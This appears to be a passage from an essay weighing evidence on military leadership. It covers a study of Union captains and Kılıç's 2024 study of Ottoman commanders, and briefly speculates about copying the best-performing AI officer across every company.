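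That goes well beyond the evidence, because the study measures cohesion and was not meant to measure strategy. Preventing desertion is much more a captain's job than a general's, and it is only one part of winning. A general who attacks in the wrong place endangers every company at once, including the well-led ones. Companies with better captains also suffered more deaths in battle, so loyal troops may increase the number of deaths a bad plan causes.

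It does show that an army can depend on good leaders without knowing how to identify them. A captain's age, wealth or occupation before the war didn't predict how good he would be, and the army promoted the best captains no faster than the others. A developer with AI officers could test thousands of versions in exercises and put copies of the best one in charge of every company. Leadership at this level would then be another form of parallel labor, at least when the troops are machines. Human soldiers might not follow a machine into gunfire, since the Union's best captains seem to have led partly by risking their own lives, and they died at a higher rate than other captains.

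Nobody has comparable figures for strategy at the top. *Assessing the Role of Military Leaders' Attributes in Military Effectiveness* (Kılıç, 2024) comes closer, with data on about 900 senior Ottoman commanders. It also compares the empire's defeat in the First Balkan War of 1912–13 with its defense of Gallipoli in 1915–16, and Kılıç concludes that the commanders' competence was a key factor. But the statistical models predict promotions rather than victories, and comparing two campaigns can't show whether better commanders or better ground made the difference. At Gallipoli the Ottomans held the hills, and their enemies had to land on the beaches below.
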